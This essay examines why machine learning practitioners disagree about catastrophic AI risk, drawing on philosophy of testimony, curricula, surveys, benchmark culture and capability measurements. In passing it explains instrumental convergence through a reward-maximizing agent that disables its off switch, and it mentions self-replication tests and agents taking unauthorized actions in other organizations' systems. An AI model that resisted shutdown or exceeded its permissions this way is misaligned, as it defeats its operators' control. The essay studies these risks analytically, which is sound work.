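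Barnett replies to the other half of the dilemma, where Lackey explains worthless agreement by irrationality. First, the explanation depends on what makes people peers. A blind copier is less rational than the person he copies but just as accurate, so if accuracy makes people peers, the two are peers and the principle is needed after all. Second, Barnett describes a case in which nobody is irrational. Millions of people can tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, by a method that is 90% reliable and that no one ever misapplies. One woman, Dawn, uses its head movements, and her method is also 90% reliable. When a chicken walks past, Dawn judges it female and the millions judge it male. An onlooker who knows all this should be undecided, because the millions share one method and so their agreement counts as one verdict against Dawn's. This holds even though the millions are as rational and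 as accurate as Dawn, and even if they discovered their method separately, without meeting.

The example is highly unrealistic, as Barnett says, but it is the closest any of these philosophers comes to the proposal about machine learning. Agreement among intelligent, sincere people who haven't influenced one another can still be no stronger evidence than one person's opinion if they all rely on the same method. Real methods leave room for judgment, and people misapply them, so agreement among practitioners who share a method would be stronger evidence than a single opinion. How much stronger depends on how often practitioners using that method reach different verdicts for reasons connected with the truth.

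From cases like this Barnett develops an "expectational" account of dependence, in which what matters is whether an informed observer should have expected the two people to agree, not whether one belief caused the other. If the observer could have been certain in advance that Chad would believe whatever Beth believed, Chad's agreement adds no evidence. The opposite extreme is that their beliefs are independent given the truth. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times in six. An observer who knows only Beth's answer should be 83% confident in it. If Chad always copies her, his agreement leaves that figure at 83%. If he is independent, it rises to 96%, because both are right in 25 cases for every one in which both are wrong. If he copies her only sometimes, the figure is between 83% and 96%.

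The account also handles the case of Chad, the student who vets Beth before copying her answer. His good opinion of Beth is evidence, and if the observer learns of it only through his agreement, the agreement is evidence too. But if the observer already knows that Chad has vetted Beth and will copy her, the copied answer adds no further evidence. Barnett can thus keep the principle that Lackey rejects while accepting most of what she says about critical reliance.

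Being unpredictable doesn't make an opinion valuable, however. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless it comes up six, in which case he writes the opposite. He is fairly reliable and nobody can be sure what he will write, but someone who already knows Beth's answer learns from his only whether he rolled a six. Differences among practitioners could be similar. If one answers 1% and another 5% because of temperament, their answers aren't copies of each other, but the two practitioners may still lack independent access to the truth.

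Dependence can also make agreement stronger evidence. If Beth and Chad have complementary strengths and almost never get the same problem wrong, an answer they agree on deserves more than 96% confidence. In the effective-number formula, ρ is then negative, and two people with an error correlation of −0.2 count as 2.5 independent people. Agreement between practitioners and people with a very different education could therefore be stronger evidence than the same amount of agreement within the profession, as long as the outsiders are also reliable on the question.

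When one person has convinced another by argument, Barnett suggests that an observer estimate how likely the listener would have been to accept the argument if it was good, and how likely if it was bad, leaving aside what the listener actually concluded. A wider gap between the two probabilities makes the listener's agreement stronger evidence that the argument is good. For a practitioner who dismisses catastrophic AI risk, the observer would estimate how likely someone with the same training, colleagues and employer would have been to dismiss it even if the risk were high.

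## What machine learning training teaches and leaves out

Nearly every practitioner studied machine learning before working in it, so training is the earliest of the common causes and probably the most widely shared. A student in a standard course learns to treat an AI system as a function, meaning a rule that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. The student collects examples with known answers and has a computer search for the function that makes the smallest average error on them. In symbols, training looks for a function f that minimizes

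(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is one of n inputs, yᵢ is the right answer for it, and ℓ (the "loss") is a penalty for getting it wrong. Textbooks call this procedure empirical risk minimization, though "risk" here only means average loss.

A function can score perfectly on its examples by memorizing them, so students also learn to hold some examples back and measure the error on those. This error predicts how well the function will do in use if future inputs come from the same distribution as the examples (roughly, if the same kinds of cases appear in the same proportions). Students then compare several models and usually keep the one with the lowest error.

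### What the syllabuses contain

Actual courses fit this description fairly well. The schedule for Stanford's *CS229* (2025), a broad introduction to machine learning, lists 20 lectures, most of them on fitting functions to data, from linear regression to neural networks. Safety appears once, as the last of four topics in a lecture on large language models. The final two lectures cover fairness, algorithmic bias, explainability and privacy. *CS 490/590* (2026) at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville moves from regression to classification to resampling. Georgia Tech's *CX 4240 Spring 2026* (2026) describes machine learning as a set of techniques for extracting useful knowledge from data.

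The assumption of a fixed distribution gets more scrutiny than critics might expect. The schedule for a project course at Carnegie Mellon includes two lectures on "distribution shift", which occurs when the data in use differ from the data in training (CMU, 2026).

Hazard analysis is harder to find. Engineers who design aircraft or chemical plants learn to start from an accident and work backward to the combinations of faults and human mistakes that could cause it. Average error on held-out examples is a poor substitute. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses has a 90% chance of not appearing in a test set of 10,000 examples, and even if it appears, it barely changes the average. The Stanford schedule also has no lecture on forecasting what future systems will be able to do.

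The course description for Stanford's *CS229* (2026) lists reinforcement learning, a theory of goal-directed agents in which an agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible over time. Its mathematics is enough to produce one of the main arguments for worrying about advanced AI. Suppose an agent earns one point per step, and each step of delay makes a point count 1% less. Running forever is then worth 100 points. If the operator is about to switch the agent off after one step, and the agent can disable the switch but loses five points by doing so, the highest-scoring policy is to disable it. Safety researchers call the general pattern "instrumental convergence": agents with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, because those subgoals help with almost any goal. A student could work out this argument after two lectures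 on reinforcement learning, but the 2025 schedule has no session on it.

A student could therefore come to see AI as a tool without ever considering whether it could be anything else, because no exercise requires it. In every exercise, a person chooses the objective, supplies the data and decides what to do with the output. The system's failures are errors, and better data or a better model reduces them. After several years of this, the idea of a system that resists correction may seem like a misunderstanding of what software is.

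Students might meet the alternative in an ethics course, if they take one. In *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) examined the requirements of 66 undergraduate AI majors and 87 AI minors. Of the majors, 77% require a machine learning course and 37.9% require a course on AI ethics. Of the minors, 24.1% require an ethics course. They also describe the 2023 computer science curriculum guidelines, which recommend machine learning and "applications and societal impact" for every student but leave "agents and cognitive systems" outside the core.

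An ethics requirement doesn't guarantee that extinction comes up. *More Than “If Time Allows”* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) analyzed 31 standalone AI ethics courses and found that 87% covered bias. Only 26% had a topic on the future of AI, the category that included superintelligence, though some courses covered the existential threat under philosophy. In technical courses, the usual ethical topics were bias, fairness and privacy, and an earlier review that the paper drew on had found that just 12% of such courses mentioned ethics at all. These older figures are closer to the education that today's practitioners received, because AI majors are so new. According to a report cited by Muzny and colleagues, only 19 American universities offered one in 2023, with 104 graduates between them.

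But syllabuses are limited evidence. As Garrett and colleagues point out, a topic missing from a syllabus may still come up in class, and doctoral students learn much of their trade from supervisors and papers. Leaving a subject out of a course also doesn't prevent people from thinking about it. Physics courses spend little time on nuclear strategy, yet physicists who built the atomic bomb were among the first to campaign about its dangers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped create modern machine learning and have taught it to many others, warn that it could endanger civilization.

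### Agre's account of his own training

Philip Agre described how a technical education can limit what a person can think. He finished a doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. In "Toward a Critical Technical Practice", Agre (1997) recalls that he arrived at graduate school knowing little beyond mathematics and computers, and took a year off to travel and read. When he came back, he still couldn't find an original thesis topic. For example, when he studied how a machine might learn a concept, he always ended up at an idea other people had already worked out, that all possible definitions of a concept form a mathematical structure called a lattice and that learning means moving around in it. Fifteen years later he could see that the idea was inescapable only for someone who had just the field's techniques to think with.

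Other disciplines were no help at first, because he "literally could not read the literatures of nontechnical fields" beyond a popular level. He knew the words but read every text as the description of a mechanism. His training had taught him that language was either formal or hopelessly vague, and that his job was to make vague language formal. When he later raised philosophical objections with his colleagues, they told him to write a program that worked better than theirs.

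Agre had a generous fellowship and supervisors who tolerated odd projects, but habits he had absorbed along with the field's techniques limited how he thought. A practitioner with similar habits might read an argument about superintelligence, find no equations or working system in it, and dismiss it as vague before judging whether it was any good.

But when Agre learned AI, researchers wrote programs that reasoned with symbols, and they described these programs as planning, deciding and pursuing goals. Agre complains that they found the suggestion that people don't live by plans nearly unintelligible. A student trained in that tradition would have had no trouble imagining a machine with goals of its own. His account is good evidence that training can narrow a person's thinking, but not that it produces the view of AI as a tool.

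Agre's critique can even be turned against safety researchers. The argument about the off switch assumes an agent that chooses the best plan for reaching a goal, and Agre thought this way of talking had trapped his field. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, reads him as holding that historically contingent metaphors shape all of AI. "Tool" and "agent" would both be examples of such metaphors.

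Agre's account is also one man's memoir, and people who never felt confined by their training had no reason to write one. Agre himself eventually moved beyond the way of thinking he had been taught, helped by reading Heidegger and Foucault and by keeping notes on the small annoyances of washing dishes. Other researchers developed similar alternatives to planning, and the approach became an established part of AI. This suggests that the training left more room for dissent than his early experience implies.

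### Field's survey of 111 experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to measure what AI experts know about safety research and whether that knowledge correlates with their views on risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. He also approached about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections and some safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, where he was a fellow. He reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% did something else.

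Those percentages match a total of 86 people, split into groups of 57, 14, 8 and 7, rather than 111. The other 25 presumably didn't answer the question about their work. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so they appear to come from only seven people.

Field asked respondents to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

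| Statement (shortened) | All who agree | Safety researchers, mean | Academics, mean | Industry, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
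| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

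Field identifies two worldviews from the correlations among the answers. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. They also want AGI sooner and know less about safety research. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and want researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

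The data don't establish his claim that the experts themselves fall into two clusters. The correlations show which beliefs tend to go together, and they would look much the same if people were spread evenly between the two views. Many respondents also hold beliefs from both lists. Since 77% think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% think those risks are overstated, at least a fifth must think both. Someone can consistently hold both beliefs by considering the risk real but smaller than its loudest advocates claim.

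The three professional groups also differ least on self-preservation drives, where one would expect the most disagreement. Academics and people in industry are nearly as likely as safety researchers to expect an AI to have them. The groups disagree much more about whether people could always turn such a system off. So most of these practitioners can evidently imagine an AI with drives of its own, and they differ from safety researchers mainly in being more confident that people would stay in control of it.

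### Who has heard of instrumental convergence?

The paper's abstract misdescribes the survey's best-known number, giving 21% as the share of experts who had heard of "instrumental convergence". That is the share who said they knew the concept well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of it, and more had if any of the 63% chose "heard of it" over "never heard of it".

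Many respondents were also unfamiliar with other safety concepts. The share who had at most heard of the term was 33% for the AI alignment problem, 58% for scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed).

However, people can know an idea without recognizing its name, as Field's own data show. He also asked about machine learning terms, and 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimization. Any introductory course starts with this procedure, and practitioners carry it out whenever they train an ordinary classifier, so many of them evidently use it without knowing what it's called. Something similar must be true of instrumental convergence, because 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge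 in advanced AI, more than twice the share who knew the term well.

### Does ignorance of safety research cause skepticism?

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

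He calls the relationship strong in his conclusion, but a correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variance in answers. The rest comes from other things, including people's carelessness in choosing a number from 1 to 5. The comparison for scalable oversight also uses small groups. About 25 people knew the concept well, so 15% of them is roughly four people.

Even this weak relationship may be due in large part to the safety researchers, who know the concepts because it's their job. If the seven of them rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did on the five-point scale (a guess), then given the spread of the other answers, the correlation would be about −0.16 even if familiarity made no difference among ordinary practitioners. The argument about machine learning training depends on the correlation without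 safety researchers, which Field doesn't report.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it, and some go on to join a fellowship where they learn the vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through the same fellowship, which may explain both their concern and their familiarity with the vocabulary. A skeptic could just as easily blame the concern on ignorance of the technology, since Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts.

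An experiment could settle the direction, and Field included a small one. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings and asked about their beliefs before and after. Three were warnings: an essay on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell; Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about other technologies; and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article on the misuse of AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance.

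This result is weak evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which practitioners would worry if someone showed them the arguments. Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each text, and groups that small would reveal only a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also unlikely to change a habit of mind that took years to form. Field interprets the lack of change as a sign of robust worldviews, but people who had already considered the arguments and found them unconvincing would have responded the same way.

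One unconvinced respondent objected to extrapolating AI progress from a graph and wrote, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." This appeal to professional training is too sweeping, since scientists routinely extrapolate when they have grounds to think a trend will continue. But the respondent also pointed out that Moore's law, extended far enough, would give impossibly small transistors, which is a good reason to ask when a trend will stop.

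### Texts by insiders, and trust in them

If the arguments themselves persuade few people, it may matter more who makes them. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reports how 28 researchers, picked at random from authors at three leading machine learning conferences, responded to AI safety texts and talks. They rated how much they liked each item, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. A blog series by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, came first, followed by a talk by Vael Gates and an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman. Pieces by Ajeya Cotra and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which people in effective altruism tend to admire, came near the bottom. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and material from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on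 existential risk.

This is what one would expect if training gives people a taste for certain kinds of argument. But the texts also differed in what they claimed. Commenters on the study pointed out that Steinhardt's series barely argues for existential risk, so researchers may have liked it because it gave them little to dispute. Gates and Burns did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Neither explanation easily accounts for the ratings of Gates's own talk, since it dealt with existential risk at length and Gates isn't an AI researcher. However, the raters probably knew that Gates was running the survey, which may have affected their ratings.

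Another commenter suspected that the authors' status had driven the ratings and suggested showing researchers the same texts with the names swapped. Gates agreed that status probably matters but doubted they would have the money or the access to researchers to run the test.

It's reasonable to trust people who build AI systems over people who don't, and few practitioners have time to read a long report on AI risk, so relying on a respected colleague's opinion is sensible. But when many practitioners rely on the same colleague, they share that colleague's errors, and a survey of them provides less independent evidence. Suppose each practitioner has a 30% chance of adopting one prominent researcher's estimate and otherwise forms an independent one that is just as error-prone. Two practitioners then both defer, and make the same error, 9% of the time. The correlation between their errors is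 0.09, so a survey of any size is worth at most about 11 independent judgments. If those who defer divide evenly among five prominent people whose errors are unrelated, the correlation falls to 0.018 and the limit rises to about 56. Nobody has measured what share of practitioners defer in this way, or to whom.

Prominent researchers also disagree about the risk. LeCun puts the probability of catastrophe below 1%, while Hinton and Bengio consider the danger serious, and each has colleagues and former students who respect his judgment. Deference to insiders would therefore tend to divide the profession into camps. This makes it a better explanation than a shared syllabus for why two researchers with similar educations might answer 0% and 25%.

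## Benchmarks as the standard of evidence

Machine learning students learn to measure a model's error on examples it has not seen. Researchers use the same procedure to decide whose work is better, and benchmarks make this comparison a public contest. Someone publishes a dataset for a task, such as a million photographs labeled with the objects in them, and sets part of it aside for testing. Research groups train their systems on the rest. Each system's score, usually the percentage of test examples it gets right, determines its rank. A group that beats the best earlier score (the "state of the art") publishes a paper with its result in bold type. Other groups then modify the winning system to try to beat it.

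The ranking can quickly settle an argument over which system is better at a task, whether or not anyone finds the winning method plausible. If a system gets 90% of 10,000 test examples right, its score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points, so a rival that scores 92% is almost certainly better at that task.

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), which draws on 45 interviews, archives and about 90,000 papers, traces benchmarking to the frustration of a funder, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Until the 1980s DARPA gave large grants to a few leading AI researchers, who disagreed about what intelligence was and had no agreed way to find out who was right. In 1985, when money was short, the program manager Allen Sears proposed a speech recognition competition. Whoever transcribed the most words correctly from an unfamiliar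 recording would win the grant, and all entrants would have to share their methods. The first contest, in 1987, matched a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon against a statistical one from the company BBN, of a kind that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly that year and easily the next, when five more teams took part.

The habit soon spread beyond DARPA. David Aha, then a graduate student, put several datasets on a public server, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that benchmark datasets were central to applied machine learning for decades afterward. According to Koch and Peterson, papers eventually needed a state-of-the-art score rather than theoretical novelty to get into a leading venue, though the score alone was not enough.

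### Why shared tasks worked

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the Stanford statistician David Donoho attributes the field's speed to three habits. Researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun, and compete on common challenges with a public leaderboard. Someone who hears of a new result can be running a modified version of the experiment within minutes. Donoho thinks progress is notably slower in fields that lack any one of the three. Scientists who share data and code but have no common challenge, for example, can't get many people to work on improving the same score.

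In an earlier article, Donoho cites the linguist Mark Liberman's summary that error rates in such contests fall by a fixed percentage each year, toward a limit that depends on the task and the data. Most of the progress comes from many small improvements. At 10% a year, an error rate of 40% would fall to 14% in a decade without a major new idea.

Shared tasks also gave researchers an answer to the charge that they were fooling themselves, because a team could point to a falling error rate as evidence of progress. In the 1960s John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had nearly ended American research on machine translation by accusing it of "glamor and deceit". He thought researchers were in awe of theories of language that did not help anyone translate.

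The success of benchmarks surprised people who knew the theory. Statisticians had advised keeping test data locked away, since researchers who see the answers may tune their systems to fit them, but machine learning practitioners published theirs online. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Practitioners who saw benchmarks succeed despite the theory have some reason to trust results over arguments.

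Donoho applies the lesson to catastrophic risk. He thinks outsiders see a steady flow of results, imagine that a mysterious power has emerged inside AI, and fall for "AI Doom" narratives with vague links between events. He works in a neighboring field and isn't a typical machine learning practitioner, but his complaint is common. His explanation of why progress is fast may well be right, but it is little help in predicting where the progress leads. If shared tasks have turned poor systems into excellent ones for decades, as he says, they could do the same for systems with dangerous abilities.

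### One dominant style of research

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks also produced an "epistemic monoculture", a field with one research program and one measure of success. In the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods were about equally accurate, and researchers also valued simplicity, mathematical guarantees and the ability to learn from little data. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in image recognition by more than ten percentage points. Its design was nearly identical to one from 1989, but its makers used graphics processors to train 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 10,000 in the older network. When accuracy decides what gets published, a researcher's safest plan is to improve the current winner slightly, often by making it larger. Research on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, while work on the other families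 stayed level even as the field grew quickly.

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that the process reinforced itself. Large networks are hard to interpret, so reviewers had little besides the score to judge them by. François Chollet, who helped develop widely used deep learning software, told Koch and Peterson, "We're not doing science here. We're doing engineering." He said that researchers build systems and use benchmarks to find out what the systems can do.

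Benchmarks were not the only cause of deep learning's dominance. Koch and Peterson also credit cheap graphics processors, enormous datasets and money from Google and Facebook. Donoho suspects that another method would have done about as well with the same investment. With only one history to study, nobody can say how much each cause contributed. Researchers can also share methods without sharing opinions. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun championed neural networks together for decades, and they now disagree sharply about the danger of AI.

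A few datasets dominate the field as well, so any fault in one of them affects many results. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied 133 tasks in Papers With Code, a public catalog of machine learning papers and datasets. For each task they computed a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is their average use. After a correction for small samples (multiplying by n/(n − 1)), G is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median G across tasks was 0.60. A task with five datasets would have that G if the datasets accounted for 55%, 25%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the use. Concentration had risen since 2015, though less in language processing. Across the catalog, more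 than half of 43,140 dataset uses involved datasets from twelve institutions.

Koch and colleagues consider some concentration on shared datasets healthy, since researchers can't compare results unless they use the same data. Such concentration also isn't clearly associated with skepticism about catastrophic AI risk. Dataset use was concentrating more slowly among language researchers than among others, yet surveys of language researchers provide some of the clearest evidence of skepticism.

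*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) analyzes 100 of the most cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Ninety-six of them presented performance as a merit, and 85 did the same for quantitative evidence. Sixty-eight mentioned no social need for the work, and 17 named one without explaining the connection. The other 15 gave some justification, which Birhane and colleagues judged rigorous in four cases. One paper discussed possible harm, another mentioned it, and the remaining 98 did neither.

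The sample is small, covers only famous papers and ends in 2019. It is also better evidence of what reviewers reward than of what authors believe. Someone writing a paper on faster training may worry a good deal about the consequences but leave them out because space is limited. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers from the same two conferences in 2016, their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. Still, someone who learned the field from the most admired papers of those years would almost never have seen harm treated as a subject for a paper.

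### From no test set to no danger

These habits don't make anyone a skeptic by themselves. They could lead to skepticism through an argument like this one:

1. A claim about AI deserves belief only if measurements support it.
2. Nobody can measure how a system that doesn't exist yet would behave.
3. So there is no evidence that future systems would cause a catastrophe.
4. So a catastrophe is very improbable.

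Machine learning's history gives the field good reason to insist on testable claims. But besides measurements, trends, analogies and theory are evidence too, though often weak. When companies decide whether to build data centers, they use such evidence to reason about systems that nobody has trained.

An absence of results lowers the probability of a danger only if somebody looked for it and would probably have found it. It is therefore a serious mistake to treat a danger as improbable just because nobody has measured it. A regulator that refuses to approve an untested drug hasn't concluded that the drug doesn't work. Suppose a practitioner puts the probability of some danger at 10%, and a test would detect the danger 80% of the time if it exists and give a false alarm 5% of the time if it doesn't. A clean result should lower the estimate to about 2%. But if nobody could run the test, the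 lack of a result is equally probable with or without the danger, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 10%.

A practitioner who thinks there is no evidence either way should decline to give a probability, as some of the Nordic researchers in the Svenska Dagbladet poll did. A practitioner who finds the lack of measurements reassuring will answer 0% or 1%.

Someone can also have respectable reasons for a low estimate of the risk. Detailed predictions about future technology usually fail, and a story with many uncertain links is improbable even if each link is fairly plausible. If a story has five links with a probability of 50% each, the whole story has a probability of about 3%. This is the best version of Donoho's complaint about vague links, but it relies on numbers that a critic can dispute, for instance by pointing out that a catastrophe might come about in several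 ways.

Researchers who consider only the risks that have a test set make a mistake similar to one LeCun once criticized in theorists. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy in an award speech at NeurIPS, because researchers didn't understand why it worked. LeCun replied that ignoring successful methods for lack of a theory was like looking for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

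It is unclear how many practitioners treat a lack of evidence of danger as proof of safety. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys give probabilities, but an answer of 0% doesn't show how the respondent arrived at it. The researchers in Gates and Burns's study asked for empirical evidence, but people can want evidence without making that inference.

### Engineering and philosophy

Jacob Steinhardt's blog series *More Is Different for AI*, which those researchers rated highest, addresses this disagreement. He began the series in January 2022, and it contrasts two approaches to the risks of machine learning, which he calls engineering and philosophy. The engineering approach starts from problems in existing systems. The philosophy approach reasons about very advanced systems in the abstract, draws only loosely on current ones and often sounds like science fiction. In his example from law, an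 engineering approach might focus on how to regulate self-driving cars, while a philosophy approach might ask whether using AI in judicial decisions could undermine liberal democracy.

Steinhardt works with current systems himself, but he thinks the field relies on them too heavily. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022), he draws on the physicist Philip Anderson's observation that a change in quantity can produce a change in kind. For instance, a large enough lump of uranium sustains a chain reaction, while a small one does not. If AI systems gain new abilities in this way as they grow, a benchmark can measure today's system accurately but reveal little about its successor. Steinhardt therefore recommends thought experiments as an additional guide in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022).

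A commenter on Steinhardt's *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* objected that all the evidence for sudden qualitative changes had come from engineering, and asked for any case in which philosophy had made the better prediction. The reply was that each approach has its strengths, that the field's default is "95% empiricism, 5% philosophy", and that something closer to 50/50 would be better. It gave no such case, and it's reasonable to want a record of successful predictions before giving philosophy half the weight. But Steinhardt's point about sudden change doesn't depend on that record. If large systems can differ in kind from small ones, then harmless behavior in small ones is poor evidence that large ones will be safe.

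### Measuring parts of the risk

The claim that nobody has any relevant measurements became much harder to defend in 2025 and 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task a system can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the system attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to the system's chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

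where t is the time a person needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time. With β = 1 and h = 1 hour, the system would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour ones. In 2025 METR estimated that h had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024. To a practitioner this is a familiar sort of graph, although forecasters have often misjudged how fast benchmark scores would rise. It bears on how soon an AI system could carry out a long project, including a harmful one, without human help.

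The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced systems for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Its 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, tests whether an AI could copy itself beyond human control, an idea that once belonged to science fiction. It divides this process into tasks that researchers can score separately. The systems tested completed many of the tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of carrying out the whole process. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) had taken unauthorized actions in other organizations' computer systems.

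A practitioner who accepts only measurements as evidence can now become more worried without changing that standard. Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe requires AI that can work alone for months, which they consider 10% likely, and a lasting failure of human control, which they consider 20% likely if such AI exists. The combined probability is 2%. If METR's results lead them to raise the first estimate to 50%, the combined probability rises to 10%, even though they have learned nothing new about control.

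The measurements are much better evidence of what AI systems can do than of whether people would permanently lose control of them, and no test can show that humanity would die as a result. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, so the results may overstate what the systems can do. A skeptic can fairly make both points, but doing so means disputing what the data imply rather than whether data exist.

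It is too early to tell whether the measurements have changed many minds. AI Impacts ran its latest survey before METR published its first estimate of the trend, so the survey's higher median can't be a response to that estimate. A further rise in the next survey would fit the idea that practitioners had been waiting for measurements, but it could also have other causes, such as public warnings by laboratory staff.

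### Critics inside the field

Practitioners also disagree about how far to trust benchmarks. The study by Koch, Denton and colleagues won a best paper award in NeurIPS's then-new datasets and benchmarks track, according to AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). In an ICML paper, Iranmanesh (2026) asks what the field loses by concentrating its evaluation, though without calling benchmarking a mistake. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews criticism from several disciplines and discusses Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks favor methods that improve reliably with scale.

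Much of the criticism concerns validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. In Koch and colleagues' catalog, for example, only about 7% of papers on image generation used datasets made for that purpose. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the theory of validity to machine learning. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes a set of diabetes records from the Pima, a Native American people, which researchers have used thousands of times as a practice problem. Taking part in research had not significantly reduced diabetes in the community.

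Doubts about the validity of benchmarks can make a person more or less worried about catastrophic risk. Koch and colleagues warn that systems sometimes score well by using shortcuts, in which case METR's figures might exaggerate what AI can do outside the test. But a system might also pass every safety test because nobody thought to test for the ability that turns out to matter. Distrust of benchmarks may also be more common than practitioners think, since language researchers surveyed in 2022 greatly overestimated their colleagues' faith in them.

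## Memories of failed AI predictions

Practitioners who doubt arguments about future AI systems can also appeal to their field's past. Some of its founders predicted that machines would soon match human intelligence. The machines didn't arrive, and the governments and companies that had paid for the research lost patience. To people who know this history, a warning about superintelligence may sound like the same prediction with a bad outcome added.

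Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made the most famous of these forecasts. In a 1957 talk he said a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, and in 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines. The mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, guessed in 1962 that it would come in 1978.

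In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill published a critical report on AI, and the British government used it as the basis for ending AI research funding at all but two universities. DARPA cut its spending on AI at about the same time. Historians disagree about when the first AI winter began and how severe it was, according to Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A leading textbook dates the field's "dose of reality" from 1966, when a committee led by John Pierce of Bell Labs saw no prospect of useful machine translation and the US government canceled its translation projects. But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson remembers the decade from 1975 as a boom.

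Much of that boom came from expert systems, programs that perform a narrow task by applying the rules human specialists use. One of them, R1, configured orders for the computer maker DEC and was saving it about $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988.

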